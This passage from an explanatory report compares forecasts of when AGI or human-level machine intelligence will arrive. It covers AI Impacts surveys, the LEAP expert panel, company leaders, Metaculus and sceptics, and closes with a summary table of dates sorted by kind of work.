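AI Impacts also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The two groups were asked about the same curve in different ways, so their answers should match. If one group's median answer is that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, the other group's median probability for 40 years should be about 50%. In 2016 the first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years, but the second group's median probability for 40 years was only 30%.

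The difference was just as clear in 2023:

| Form of the question | Time until an even chance of HLMI | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Name a year for each probability | 17 years | 2040 |
| Name a probability for each year | 34 years | 2057 |
| Both combined | 24 years | 2047 |

One possible explanation is that people asked to name a year for a 90% chance must accept that HLMI will almost certainly come, and then only have to decide when. People asked for the probability ten years from now can start with 1% and stay low for the later dates. The choice between these two reasonable questions makes a difference of 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast fell between 2022 and 2023.

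The fall still reflects a real change of opinion. Both surveys used the same mixture of questions, and forecasts moved significantly earlier even among people who named years. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Repeated surveys are therefore better at showing which way opinion is moving than at giving a date.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

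The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the first surveys, covers 339 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and their professions explained very little of it. Economists, for example, were not noticeably more sceptical than people at AI companies.

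The eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included a question on AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. The question used the LEAP definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical work. The system has to be on sale to customers, and it is compared with how well professionals worked in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people become more productive.

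The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who also gave an 80% chance. The experts' dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. To include it, multiply the two probabilities:

$$P(\text{AGI by year } t) = P(\text{AGI before 2100}) \times P(\text{by } t \mid \text{before 2100})$$

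| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On this calculation, the experts gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the late 2050s, several years later than the date people usually quote. The result is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions, and those answers may have come from different people. The table also shows that the experts gave AGI about a one in five chance of arriving within 13 years.

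The panel also forecast METR's time horizons. When the survey began, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase forecast for the end of the year had already happened.

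The experts expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it to do so by 2028. By November 2026, the 50% horizon was about 40 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still held, the 80% horizon in November would have been about seven hours, close to the eight hours the experts expected by 2030. This comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

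Another of the panel's forecasts has already come true. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave it 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, came about a year later.

This gives some reason to expect the panel's AGI date to move earlier, though perhaps not by much. The experts put AGI 20 years after the eight-hour horizon, so they evidently think most of the difficulty lies in something other than long software tasks. They have also changed their minds slowly so far. In the first and eighth waves, nine months apart, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'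 from 7.50 to 7.89.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the AGI question excludes physical work, and the panel forecast robotics in a separate survey wave. The first waves included a question about driverless cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the public expected 12%. That share depends on permits and the number of cars as well as on how well they drive.

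### Forecasts of what other experts will say

Some of LEAP's questions have no agreed way of deciding the answer. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at that time, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

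Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who thinks 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30% whether they are fairly sure or almost certain of that figure, and the answer does not show how likely they think slow progress is.

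Connacher Murphy, who helped write the report, defended asking people to predict the panel's verdict on the grounds that it lets the organisers reward accurate answers to a question that would otherwise be a matter of opinion. The institute nevertheless corrected its wording by December 2025, and the report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard also argued that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. People who saw it labelled "slow" might have raised their expectations to match. Murphy replied that respondents only had to choose the closest scenario, and that some of them thought the slow one had already happened. Testing whether the choice of scenarios affected the answers would require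 giving other experts a different set, much as AI Impacts asked its question in two forms.

The correction does not apply directly to the AGI question in the eighth wave, where panellists do estimate a probability. However, they are forecasting when more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects a system to meet the definition in 2040, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2045, should answer 2045. The panel could also agree too early, if a system is impressive but still fails in occupations that few panellists know well. The 2050 date is therefore a forecast of when experts will recognise AGI, which may be some years before or after it arrives.

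### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies give much earlier dates. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or by late 2029. In August 2025 his estimate was five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. Hassabis has suggested testing for AGI by seeing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, a test very few people could pass.

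Shane Legg, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which means a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, without matching the greatest human achievements. In November 2026 he provisionally put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg and Hassabis could both be right even if AI took another year or two to get from Legg's standard to Hassabis's.

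Other leaders have made similar forecasts. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before Donald Trump's second presidential term ends in January 2029. Elon Musk went further in December 2024, saying AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, the best models still could not store long-term memories, which any healthy adult can do.

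Company leaders have an interest in predicting early dates, which help a company attract investors and staff. They also see models months before outsiders do, and may know of progress that LEAP's experts do not. Todd compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress to October 2026, and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while most other groups expected too little progress. Developments that the leaders predicted would take six months typically took between six and 18 months.

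Scaling Hassabis's three years by the same proportion would give three to nine years, or 2029 to 2035. This is a weak forecast, because a ratio that held over several months may not hold over several years. But it suggests that a forecaster's stake in early dates is not enough reason to dismiss them.

### Forecasting platforms and sceptics

On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had a median of 2043 in 2023. To count as AGI in the best-known Metaculus question, one system must pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car. This requires some manual skill, but much less than HLMI. Metaculus forecasters earn a reputation for accuracy and have little to gain from predicting an early date, although those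 who choose to forecast AGI are probably more interested in AI than most.

Sceptics often have a more demanding event in mind. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about "self-sufficient AI", which could keep itself going without people. It would need robots to maintain its power plants and chip factories, so it would have to master physical as well as mental work. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

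Timothy B. Lee's main reason was his experience reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which had always taken longer than people expected. This is a good reason to expect delays with robots, but it has less bearing on mental work, where progress has been faster than most recent forecasts predicted. Unlike the company leaders, Lee has no product to sell.

Brooks gives no date for AGI, but argues that serving a whole city is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. A Waymo car once failed to take him home, even after he spent more than 20 minutes with customer support. He also observes that technologies that reshaped the economy took more than 50 years to do so. His argument is mainly about adoption, which the definitions of HLMI and full automation exclude. Someone could accept all of it and still expect a machine capable of every job by 2040,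 with most people still employed for decades afterwards.

*Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had brought its dates forward in recent years. The review was published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages work on AI risks. It concluded that none of the groups looked especially reliable, and that their forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030. A good forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier, so forecasters who keep moving their dates in the same direction have probably been reacting too slowly. But the direction can change, as it did when the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back during 2025.

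### Dates sorted by what they describe

LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, so AGI should arrive first. Yet LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AGI, while the AI researchers gave 2047 for HLMI. The two groups answered different kinds of question in different years, and forecasts of the same event can differ by more than forecasts of different events. The gap between the two dates therefore does not show how long robots will take to catch up with software.

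The household robot forecasts in the table below are for much less than human-level physical ability. Metaculus's date, which Bouchard quotes from December 2025, is for robots that can do various chores, and Jonathan Hurst's ten-year estimate is for useful home robots.

| Event | Forecaster | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental work** | | |
| Minimal AGI | Legg, November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
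| AGI, the full range of human cognition | Hassabis, October 2026 | Within two to three years |
| AGI (LEAP), if it comes before 2100 | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Median 2047 |
| AGI (LEAP), if it comes before 2100 | Experts, spring 2026 | Median 2050 |
| **Mental work and some manual skill** | | |
| AGI (Metaculus) | Metaculus users, 2025 | Median 2031 |
| **Mental and physical work** | | |
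| HLMI | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra | Over 50% within ten years |
| Self-sufficient AI | Timothy B. Lee | Median 50 years |
| **Particular physical tasks** | | |
| Driverless cars provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips | LEAP experts, 2025 | End of 2030 |
| Household robots that do various chores | Metaculus users, December 2025 | Mid-2032 |
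| Useful home robots | Hurst | About ten years |
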